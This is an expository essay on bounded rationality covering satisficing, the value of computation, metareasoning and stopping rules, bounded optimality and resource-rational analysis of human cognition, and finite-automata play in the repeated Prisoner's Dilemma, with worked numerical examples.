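Arthur simulated the bar on a computer. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each person a random set of them, for example 6, 12 or 23. One rule predicts the same attendance as last week, and another the same as two weeks ago. A third mirrors last week's figure around 50, so that 35 becomes 65. After a week with 35 people, someone using the first rule goes to the bar, and someone using the third stays at home. Everyone then learns the new attendance, updates the record of each rule they hold, and the next week uses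 the one that has been most accurate.

Attendance kept going up and down, but its average always settled at 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. The mix stayed about the same even though people kept switching rules.

To explain the balance, Arthur imagined that 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while. Only about 30 people would come, so people would switch from the rules that predicted a crowd to the more accurate ones that predicted about 30. Regular cycles disappear for a similar reason. If several people expect a crowd because the bar was full three weeks ago, they stay at home, and the pattern breaks. Arthur thought it would be hard to turn this argument into a proof. The argument also depends on some variety in the rules, because if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would turn up every week.

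An average of 60 doesn't mean that people choose well. In a week when 75 come, all 75 have a bad evening, and in a week when 45 come, 14 more could have enjoyed themselves. A rota would do better, but the model doesn't let people arrange one. Arthur expected that more sophisticated forecasting would make little difference to the results, but he reported no experiments with it. The model is better evidence that crude rules can produce a stable pattern without anyone planning it than that they serve the people who use them. (Logical induction also relies on competition among many rules, which there take the form of traders in a market.)

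### Is satisficing only a description?

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian wrote in 1995 that satisficing had produced descriptive models of how people decide, but not a general framework for how they ought to. Calling the results only descriptive is too harsh. Simon wanted his definitions to guide the design and use of computers as well as to describe people, and by 1978 he could point to management science, where researchers were advising firms.

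One of Simon's projects dealt with a factory whose orders go up and down unpredictably. The firm can hire and lay off workers to follow the orders, or keep production steady and hold more stock. Computers of the time usually couldn't find the exact best policy, so Simon, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth assumed that every cost follows a quadratic curve. The best policy is then a simple linear formula that needs only the expected level of future sales, not their whole distribution. The formula is optimal for the simplified factory and, if all goes well, satisfactory for the real one.

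Simon described two ways to satisfice. A manager can find the best decision in a simplified model, or look for a good enough decision in a more realistic one. Both are prescriptions for how a manager should decide.

The second part of the judgement is fair. Simon remarked that neither way of satisficing is better in general, and he gave no rule for choosing between them. Nor did he say how high an aspiration level should start or how fast it should fall, although the starting level alone made the difference between 0.76 and 0.69 for the seller. He wrote in 1955 that to say whether one decision procedure is more rational than another, we usually have to construct a broader criterion of rationality that covers both, but he didn't supply one. The seller can therefore learn from his theory how to use an aspiration level, but not whether she should spend less time adjusting it and more time finding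 out what houses sell for.

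## When should a reasoner stop thinking and act?

Just as the house seller paid for each new offer, a reasoner uses up at least some time with each further step of thought, and Good wanted decisions to take that into account. In 1971 he called the usual ideal, which ignores the time and effort of thinking, type I rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his definition of type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess player with a minute left who plays a decent move after ten seconds may be type II rational without being type I rational.

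Thinking is worthwhile only if it can change the reasoner's mind, and a logically omniscient reasoner has nothing to learn from thinking. I. J. Good therefore needed credences that can change without new evidence, which he called dynamic probabilities. A chess player might start with credence 0.5 that her attack wins and reach 0.9 after five minutes of calculation, even though she could see every piece from the start.

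A reasoner also has to choose which computations to perform, and logic doesn't make that choice for her. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, quotes Alan Turing's remark that at every stage a logical system permits a very large number of next steps. Choosing well among them makes a reasoner brilliant instead of "footling", though a footling reasoner's steps may all be valid. Metareasoning is reasoning about this choice and about when to stop. Icard analyses it as a problem about the value of information, in which the reasoner spends resources to learn the result of a computation, much as a scientist does to learn the result of an experiment.

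### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a method for controlling search in the late 1980s. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is:

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ U(a | r)] − maxₐ U(a) − cost(c)

U(a) is the expected utility of act a under the reasoner's current credences, and U(a | r) is its expected utility after the computation returns result r. The first term is the expected utility of whichever act would look best after the computation, averaged over the possible results. The second term is the expected utility of the act that looks best now.

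We can apply this to the digit bet, using a remote digit of pi that a computer can still calculate. A reasoner with credence 1/2 that the digit is 1 would take the sure 0.6 if it had to act at once. If it computes the digit first, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as an omniscient agent's average. So the computation is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.2.

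The result depends on the starting credence:

| Credence that the digit is 1 | Value of acting now | Value of computing first, before costs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The laws of probability allow only the first and last rows, where computing has no value. So expected utility theory can account for the resources that thinking uses, which Savage doubted, but only if the reasoner's credence in a logical fact is strictly between 0 and 1.

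Metareasoning takes the reasoner's credence as given, and a bad credence leads to bad decisions about when to think. Suppose a reasoner can take a sure 0.6 or a bet worth 1 if a certain digit is a one. Half of all such digits are ones, and computing the digit first subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. A reasoner with credence 1/2 that the digit is a one computes it and nets 0.7 on average. A reasoner with credence 0.1 expects to gain only 0.04 from computing, before the 0.1 is subtracted, so it takes the 0.6 every time.

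The formula also requires that the reasoner trust its later credences. In the example, it expects its credence to become 1 or 0 with equal probability, and these average to its present credence of 1/2. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation, and the same argument applies to free computation as long as the reasoner has this kind of trust.

A computation that can't change the act has no value, however interesting its result. A chess player with only one legal move should play it. For a game-playing program, Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit of looking further into a move that isn't currently the favourite:

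benefit = ∫ p(x)·(x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

Here α is the value of the current favourite, and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's estimated value after the computation. Only estimates above α add to the benefit, because lower ones don't change the choice. If the new estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and α is 0.8, the benefit is 0.02. This is why the house seller, who paid 0.02 for each offer, stopped at 0.8.

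### A loop with three options

In Russell's procedure, the program keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then takes the move that looks best.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of the loop. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option C has a known value, say 1. The reasoner can work out exactly what A or B is worth, but each calculation subtracts 0.2 from the value it ends up with.

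Before any computation, B and C are both worth 1 and A is worth 0 on average. Working out A would raise the best value by 0.5 half the time, an average gain of 0.25, or 0.05 after subtracting 0.2 for the computation. Working out B would raise it by 0.75 half the time and leave C to fall back on otherwise, an average gain of 0.175 after the same subtraction. So the reasoner works out B first. If B is worth 1.75, nothing about A could change the choice, so the reasoner takes B. If B is worth 0.25, working out A still has a net value of 0.05, so the reasoner does that too and takes the better of A and C. On average it ends up with 1.2 after subtracting for computation, against 1 for acting at once.

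If C is worth 0 rather than 1, the reasoner starts with A instead, although neither A nor B has changed. Even if B turned out to be worth 0.25, it would look better than A and C, so working out B alone can't change the choice.

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this approach in a program for the board game Othello. It soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search that scored positions the same way, and it examined far fewer positions. In a small test of Russell's refined version, the program won six of eight games against an alpha-beta search six moves deep, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to tell much about playing strength, but the difference in positions examined is too large to be an accident. These counts leave out the time a program spends choosing which positions to examine.

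### Stopping one step too early

The loop treats each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald themselves called this single-step assumption untenable in general.

The one-step formula fails for a bet that pays 1 if two remote binary digits of pi are equal, where each digit costs 0.05 to compute and the sure alternative is again 0.6. After computing one digit, the reasoner's credence that the two are equal would still be 1/2, so it would still take the 0.6. By the formula, the first digit is therefore worth −0.05, and the reasoner computes neither. If it computed both, it would net 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average.

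To get this right, the reasoner has to work backwards from the end. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the rule for a fixed cost c per step:

F_k = max(W_k, F_{k+1} − c)

W_k is the value of stopping after k steps, and F_k is the value of choosing as well as possible from then on. In the two-digit bet, W is 0.6 after zero digits, 0.6 after one and 0.8 after two. F₂ is 0.8, F₁ is 0.75 and F₀ is 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 for stopping at once. The first digit is worth computing, even though it leaves W at 0.6, because the second can then raise W to 0.8.

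Developers of language models often train estimators to predict what share of the continuations of a half-finished piece of reasoning will reach a correct answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that a decision to stop also depends on how good the current answer is. If 80% of continuations would end correctly and the current answer is also 80% likely to be correct, more thinking would not improve accuracy on average.

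### Thinking as a series of decisions

Hay and his colleagues recast the whole problem as a sequential decision problem. The state is the list of results so far. At each state the reasoner either performs another computation, which costs c, or stops and receives the expected utility of the option that looks best. It tries to maximise

E[(value of the best-looking option when it stops) − c·N]

where N is the number of computations it performs. The model can include chains of computations that only help together, so its optimal policy handles the two-digit bet correctly.

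Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Whenever the rule leads to another computation, the optimal policy also computes something. If the rule would stop the reasoner now and in every state reachable from here, then stopping now is optimal. The two-digit bet doesn't meet this condition, because after the first digit the rule would lead the reasoner to compute the second.

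They also found that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If knowing everything would raise the expected result from 0.6 to 0.8 and each computation subtracts 0.01, the average can't exceed 20. With a higher average, thinking would subtract more than even perfect knowledge could add.

A single run can still last much longer than average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. The reasoner can simulate the second option, but each simulation reduces its final payoff by 0.006. Its best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. From a tie, the chance of another tie after two more simulations is 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3, which seems to be a slip). About one run in 3,300 is therefore still tied after 20 simulations and should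 continue. No fixed number of simulations is always enough, although the reasoner eventually stops with probability 1.

In other cases, the number of simulations has a firm cap. If the second option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the alternative is worth a known λ, the optimal policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 237 when λ is 0.6 and c is 0.001. Because of the cap, a computer can find the optimal policy by working backwards, as in the two-digit bet.

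For many options at once, this takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy, which looks any number of computations ahead but considers only one option at a time. In the two-digit bet, it would compute both digits, since both concern the same option. In simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule and the other methods they tried. The one-step rule stopped early because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

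Hay and colleagues also compared their approach with UCT, a method for the game of Go that uses mathematics developed for choosing among slot machines. A gambler loses money by trying a bad machine, so he has reason to avoid machines that look bad. But simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and the mathematics has no rule for when to stop simulating and play. Hay and colleagues changed how a Go program chose simulations for its next move, and let it stop early and save the unused ones for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations a move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original. They used a strong version of the program but not its strongest, and they found the stopping threshold by trial instead of deriving it.

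### Who decides how long to think about thinking?

Estimating what a computation is worth is itself a computation, so a reasoner could also ask whether the estimate is worth making. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Deliberating takes time and effort, so she also has to choose how to deliberate. That choice takes time and effort too, so she has to choose how to make it, and the series of choices seems to have no end.

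Deciding what to think about and when to stop can itself require a lot of computation. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved that three basic versions of this problem are computationally hard, and argued that most real systems would have to deal with them. Russell and Subramanian say that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than making the original decision.

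These results concern finding the optimum, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a modest amount of metareasoning can still be worthwhile. Suppose a reasoner faces the one-digit bet many times, and computing the digit costs 0.05 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Always taking the safe option yields 0.6, and always computing yields an average of 0.525. If the reasoner can find out the cost in advance for 0.01, it can compute the digit only when that costs 0.05 and average 0.665. A third level of thought, about when to skip that check, could add at most 0.01, because no policy can average more than 0.675 here. When the second level costs little and works well, higher levels can add little. Thorstad likewise holds that the costs rise rapidly from level to level while the benefits soon diminish. But we could calculate the third level's limit of 0.01 only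 because we knew how often each cost occurs.

Theorists have also tried to end the regress by argument. In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman showed that the series of problems can converge to a limit problem that contains every option, including every way of deliberating. Thorstad objects that a limited reasoner hardly faces this limit problem, since reaching it typically takes uncountably many levels. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and acting, arguing that the result will be good enough. Thorstad replies that nothing guarantees this, and that satisficing raises its own questions, such as where to set the aspiration level.

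Thorstad would judge the act, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate separately, each by whether any alternative had higher expected utility. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would waste a great deal of effort, so not checking this one may have been rational, even though the answer is wrong. On this view, a stopping rule can be rational even if nobody ever deliberated about it. The standard therefore avoids the regress, but the reasoner still needs some way to get a good rule.

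A reasoner could decide when to stop by a fixed rule that takes little computation. Chess programs that search to a set depth do this, and so does a program that follows Russell's loop without checking whether the loop is worth running. Sometimes such a rule is the best one. The house seller, for example, could use the same acceptance price every day. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Hammar and colleagues found that the stopping threshold for repeated self-correction also doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. A fixed amount of thinking is harder to defend. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) argues that when the value of another step differs from case to case, a rational stopping rule has to depend on the current state of the reasoning.

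The reasoner can also learn its stopping rule from experience. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a model by Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths in which people learn which strategy suits which problem. The model matched several features of human choices, including how people carry their strategies over to new problems. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the idea to a program that predicts the consequences of actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. In training, the program measures how much each refinement reduces the error and learns to continue only when it predicts a large enough gain. This avoids an explicit calculation at every step, but a rule trained on single-step gains can stop too early, as Russell and Wefald's can. Such a rule is safer when each refinement helps less than the one before.

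Recent evidence on how well language models manage their own thinking is mixed. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* also reports Fan and colleagues' finding that models responded only weakly to how many points each question was worth when they had to divide a fixed amount of reasoning among several questions. A type II rational reasoner would devote more reasoning to questions where more was at stake. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added an explicit step for deciding what work to do next, which improved results for three leading models on four benchmarks. The modified agent also used more of its computing allowance, so better choices may not account for all of the improvement.

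A stopping rule is easy to misjudge from single cases. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that a person who quickly gives up on a problem may have judged, perhaps correctly, that continuing wasn't worth the effort. To measure the value of further thinking to a model, the paper proposes giving the model randomly chosen amounts of computation on the same problem and comparing its success rates.

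A learner still suffers the consequences of its early mistakes, and someone facing a single decision has no time to learn. Russell and Subramanian therefore have the designer search for the best program for a given machine before the program has to make any decisions.

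## What is the best program for a given machine?

No computer can play perfect chess under tournament rules, but some program must be the best that a particular computer can run. Russell and Subramanian take that program as the standard of rationality. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected score in the same environment. The term goes back to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who used it in 1987.

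They judge programs because a designer can't choose acts or computations directly, only the program that produces them. They compare this to a shift in ethics from judging each act by its consequences to judging general rules by theirs.

### Acts, computations and programs

Russell and Subramanian make the standard exact by separating what an agent does from the program behind it. An agent function gives the action the agent takes after each possible history of percepts. Doing nothing counts as an action, so a player who is still thinking has a different agent function from one who has already moved. An agent program is the code that produces this behaviour on a machine M. At each time step, M takes in a percept, updates the program's internal state and outputs an action. The environment consists of a set of states, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives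 of it.

The bounded-optimal program is then:

l_opt = argmax Σ p(E)·V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

Here p(E) is the probability that the program will face environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. "Argmax" selects the program with the largest sum. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain it.

A perfectly rational agent maximises the same sum over all agent functions, including those that no program on M can produce in time. In timed games against grandmasters, it would make the best move at every moment, given the state of the clock. A program that searched every line of play to the end would return the move that was best when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian call this calculative rationality, and say it was the notion AI researchers studied. Such a program might take 10^50 times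 too long, and so lose on time.

Metalevel rationality, their name for Good's type II rationality, accounts for the time spent thinking about a move but not the time spent deciding what to think about. Bounded optimality accounts for both, because V depends on what happens when the machine runs the program.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score. Russell and Subramanian did not identify such a program. It may well blunder in some positions, but it can make a blunder and still be the best if every program that avoids that blunder loses more points elsewhere.

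### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's proofs concern a simpler machine, an automated mail sorter that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Slower reading procedures are more accurate, but the machine jams if it hasn't dealt with a letter before the next one arrives. In their model, a signal announces the next letter, and the machine then acts on the best reading it has. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a wrongly sorted one 0. The machine can also put a letter in a reject bin, which may be better than guessing.

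A program for this machine is a list of reading procedures to run in order. Each procedure has a running time t and a quality q, which is the probability that it reads the code correctly. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the value of the result by c, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest q − c·t.

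An uncertain deadline makes it worthwhile to run several procedures. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The deadline is the arrival of the next letter, which is equally likely at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a letter not read by then is worth nothing.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
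| Slow only | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69 |

In the last row, the next letter has a 40% chance of arriving between the first and fifth seconds, when only the quick reading is ready, and a 50% chance of arriving later.

Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best sequence that runs its procedures in increasing order of quality, since a reading worse than the machine's current one only causes delay. With 40 procedures, this still leaves about a trillion sequences. Their algorithm finds the best one by filling in a table, in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million.

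They tried this in a simulation with 40 such neural networks. A network that ran for t seconds read the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for one second and 99% for five. The existing sorter they took as a model used a single network. Performance peaked at about six letters a minute for both the best single network and the best sequence, and at that rate the sequence scored about 7% higher because it rejected fewer letters. The sequence needed no extra hardware and kept its performance when letters arrived less regularly.

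These proofs cover only machines that run fixed sequences of ready-made procedures. On a real chip, a slow network that started from the quick network's result might do even better, but the model doesn't allow such a program. Russell and Subramanian left procedures that build on each other's results to later work.

### A machine four times as fast

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster chip may have a different best program. People who study algorithms avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors, so they don't count it as a real advance if someone makes a sorting method twice as fast. Russell and Subramanian allow the same slack in asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property on M if there are constants k and n₀ such that

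V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. So the program may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but the speedup must not depend on the environment's complexity. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the deadlines don't change and the letters keep coming at the same rate.

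This slack makes it possible to build large programs from separately designed parts. Suppose the sorter has to read an address and then look up a delivery route. The best program for reading an address in two seconds may differ from the best one for reading it in six, and the time available for reading depends on how long the lookup takes. To make the whole sorter strictly optimal, a designer therefore has to design the parts together, and may have to redesign all of them when one changes.

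Russell and Subramanian instead build a reader that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 time unit, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and always keeps its best result. If the deadline turns out to be t, the first program designed for a deadline of at least t was designed for less than 2t. Because the deadlines double, all the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them before t. The reader then has a result at least as good as that of the best program for a deadline of t on the original machine.

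With the quick and slow procedures and a time unit of half a second, the list has four entries: nothing, quick, quick, slow. On the faster machine, the quick result is ready after 0.25 seconds and the slow one after 1.5 seconds. On the original machine, the best sequence produces them after 1 second and 5 seconds.

Shlomo Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that when such components form a tree, a designer who knows the total time can divide it among them with little computation. She can then use the same doubling method to make the whole system work for any total time.

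A program of this kind still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, it stops at the signal. If each second of delay lowers the value of the result, someone has to specify the quality of result at which it stops. Russell and Subramanian call this quality an aspiration level, Simon's term, and calculate it from the result that the best program for that rate of loss would reach.

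A factor of four is a lot to ignore in practice. A post office would want to know if it could get 7% more from its existing machine, but the asymptotic standard doesn't distinguish the best sequence from many slightly worse ones.

### The brain as the machine

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat the brain as the machine and ask which of the procedures it can carry out is best. For a single decision, the resource-rational heuristic is:

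h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost of time and mental resources] }, over all heuristics h that the brain can carry out

The researcher describes the problem that people face, proposes a set of basic mental operations and the resources each one uses, and derives the best procedure. She accounts for what else the person could have done with the same time and attention. She then compares the procedure's predictions with what people do and revises her assumptions if the two don't match.

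Stigler's car buyer had to work out for himself when to stop searching. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved the equation for most decisions, so they don't assume that people ever solve it themselves. They think the solution is often a simple heuristic such as satisficing.

A well-known test case is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a first guess. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an exact estimate. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped on a high number, although that number was irrelevant to the question.

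Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, explained this as a sensible use of limited time. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and improves the estimate in many small steps, and it may be best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the anchor. In a simplified version, the anchor is 10 minutes from the right answer and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. If the person loses 10 points for each minute of error, the first five steps save 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2 and 8.2 points. If the time for each step is worth 9 points, she should stop after four steps, with an error of about 4 minutes. If it is worth 15 points, she should stop after two, with an error of 6.4 minutes.

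The model predicts that people will adjust less when time is penalized more heavily and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with 30 people recruited online, six of whom they excluded for misunderstanding the task. Participants saw a bus timetable, examples of past departures and the time at which a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when he would get on a bus. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Participants lost 30 points per second in some rounds and 10 points per unit of error in others. In the remaining rounds, both penalties or neither applied.

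Nobody gave them an anchor. The researchers inferred from the answers that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes, and measured how far they moved from there towards the actual departure time:

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both effects went in the predicted direction and were too large to put down to chance. The percentages themselves are less informative, because the bus times were partly random and even an ideal forecaster would have scored below 100%. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment, which used only two levels of each cost, can't show whether people adjust their effort gradually or just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

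Researchers have since extended the approach to other tasks. *Pause before action* (2025) used the anchoring model to simulate 500 people judging whether more than half the squares in a grid were black. *Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time* (2025) discusses models of how people estimate the number of objects they see briefly. In one, a person takes in information at a rate R up to a capacity B, so the most she can have after t seconds is the smaller of R·t and B, and her answers are as accurate as that limit allows. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) applies the approach to mathematical problem-solving. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), people working on AI alignment have also adopted it, because they want AI systems to serve people with limited thinking and possibly inconsistent preferences.

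### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

One result of the bus experiment doesn't fit a simple version of the theory. When participants lost no points for errors but 30 points for every second, anyone who cared only about points should have clicked at once. On average, people still moved about 20% of the way. A defender could plausibly reply that they also wanted to be right, because 100 points were worth only one cent. But a researcher who can add a motive or a penalty whenever a prediction fails can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

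There are formal versions of this worry. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) points out that if a model charges for program size, the modeller can make an agent choose a particular program simply by setting the charge appropriately. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) presents an impossibility result that applies even when the costs are known: an observer who knows what information costs an agent, but not what the agent wants, can rule out hardly any behaviour except choices that would need infinitely expensive information. Some modellers value this flexibility. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) treats it as an advantage of a general cost function that experimenters can use the function to encode different biases.

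The best reply is to specify the costs before looking at the behaviour. Researchers partly did this in the bus experiment, where they changed the costs and predicted which way people would respond. They can also estimate someone's costs in one task and use them to predict her behaviour in another. Such predictions sometimes fail. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most dots in a set are moving, people gather more evidence than would maximize their reward per unit of time.

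After such a failure, Lieder and Griffiths have the researcher revise the assumed problem or constraints and try again, or stop with an unexplained gap once she has made a reasonable attempt to model the constraints. So the method tends to keep the assumption of optimality and change the other assumptions. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from using the method to claiming that people are resource-rational. They do say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and that they offer a method, not a new standard for judging people. Treating it as a method seems right. Assuming optimality is a productive way to find hypotheses, but a good fit is weak evidence that people are optimal if the researcher chose the constraints after seeing the data.

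### What the designer has to know

With a real machine, the designer can measure the costs, but she still needs the probabilities p(E). If the designer of the two-procedure sorter believes letters never arrive less than 4 seconds apart, she installs only the slow procedure. If the gap between letters can actually be anything from 0 to 10 seconds, she gets 0.54 per letter instead of 0.69.

Learning can supply some of what the designer doesn't know. Russell and Subramanian consider procedures that are learned from examples and whose quality is also estimated from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate is off by at most δ, the program built from them is within ε + 2δ of the bounded-optimal one. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The result still assumes the designer knows how the deadlines are distributed,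 although the doubling method doesn't need this assumption if the machine is faster. Lieder and Griffiths similarly allow for what people don't know. They replace the true environment in their formula with an average over the environments consistent with a person's experience and the past of the species.

Even a designer who knows the environment may be unable to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs than theirs. But the designer only has to search once for a program that will run many times. If finding the best sequence used up as much value as sorting 10,000 letters produces, a gain of 7% per letter would make up for it after about 143,000 letters, or 17 days at six letters a minute. A computer can do some of the searching. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats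 the search for a resource-rational strategy as a sequential decision problem about which computation to perform next, much as Hay and his colleagues did. People's heuristics come from evolution and learning, which are also limited, so Lieder and Griffiths don't expect these heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes between asking which trade-off of accuracy against resources is best and asking whether any efficient algorithm can achieve it. Bounded optimality compares only programs that the machine can run, so the machine can always run the best one. A model that limits only how much information a person takes in does not guarantee that its best strategy is achievable, because the best use of that information may require more calculation than a brain can do in time.

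Facts that nobody has computed cause a deeper problem, as they did with the one-line program for Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose a designer has to write a program that, for each of a thousand particular remote binary digits of pi, either bets on the digit or takes a sure 0.6. The best program has the right digits written into it, which takes only 125 bytes, and nobody can tell which program that is. The designer could instead assign probabilities to environments in which the digits come out differently, and the best program would then always take the 0.6. But bounded optimality doesn't say what those probabilities should be. The problem is less severe if the bets range over far more digits than the machine can store, because the best program then presumably computes the near digits and takes the 0.6 on the remote ones.

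Oesterheld and colleagues contrast bounded optimality with their own theory of an agent that learns. In their view, Russell and his co-authors move the decision from the agent to its designer. Oesterheld and colleagues can give a general recipe for building their agent, while a bounded-optimal one is usually hard to design. But their agent only has to do well in the limit, whereas the best sequence for the mail sorter has its 7% advantage, on average, from the first letter.

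Moving the decision to the designer helps with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where the box contains 1 only if the agent's program takes the sure 1/2. The designer can see that a program that takes the 1/2 earns 1/2 and one that takes the box earns nothing, so her choice is easy. But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that she may face such paradoxes herself. Suppose a rival predicts which program she will install and fills the box accordingly before she installs it. If she knows she will install the program that takes the 1/2, she also knows that the box is full and that the other program would earn more.

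## What changes when computation has a price or memory a limit?

A designer whose rival predicts her program is playing a game, and game theorists have their own tradition of work on limited reasoners. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* traces that tradition to two papers on a puzzle about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1985, Abraham Neyman limited how much memory players could have. In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein let players have as much memory as they liked but penalized them for having more.

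### Too little memory to cheat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Each player gets 2 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single game both defect.

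Suppose both players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Their choices in round 99 can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Always defecting is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing just her own. Each player ends up with −300 when they could have had 300. In experiments, however, people often cooperate throughout.

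Neyman modelled the players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The strategy tit for tat needs two states. The machine starts in the first state, where it cooperates, and stays there as long as the opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, it goes to the second state, where it defects, and it returns to the first state once the opponent cooperates again.

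Two tit-for-tat machines earn 300 each over 100 rounds. A player could earn 302 against tit for tat by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, but this takes 100 states. While the opponent keeps cooperating, a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats the same moves forever, so it needs a new state for every round it counts. A smaller machine can only defect sooner, and tit for tat then retaliates. For example, a machine that defects in the last two rounds earns 5 and then loses 3, for a total of 2, instead of the 6 it would earn by cooperating in both.

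Mutual tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium if both machines have at least 2 states and fewer than 100. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives Neyman's result in this form. The players cooperate because they lack a resource, as *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out, although limits on computing usually keep people from doing the best thing.

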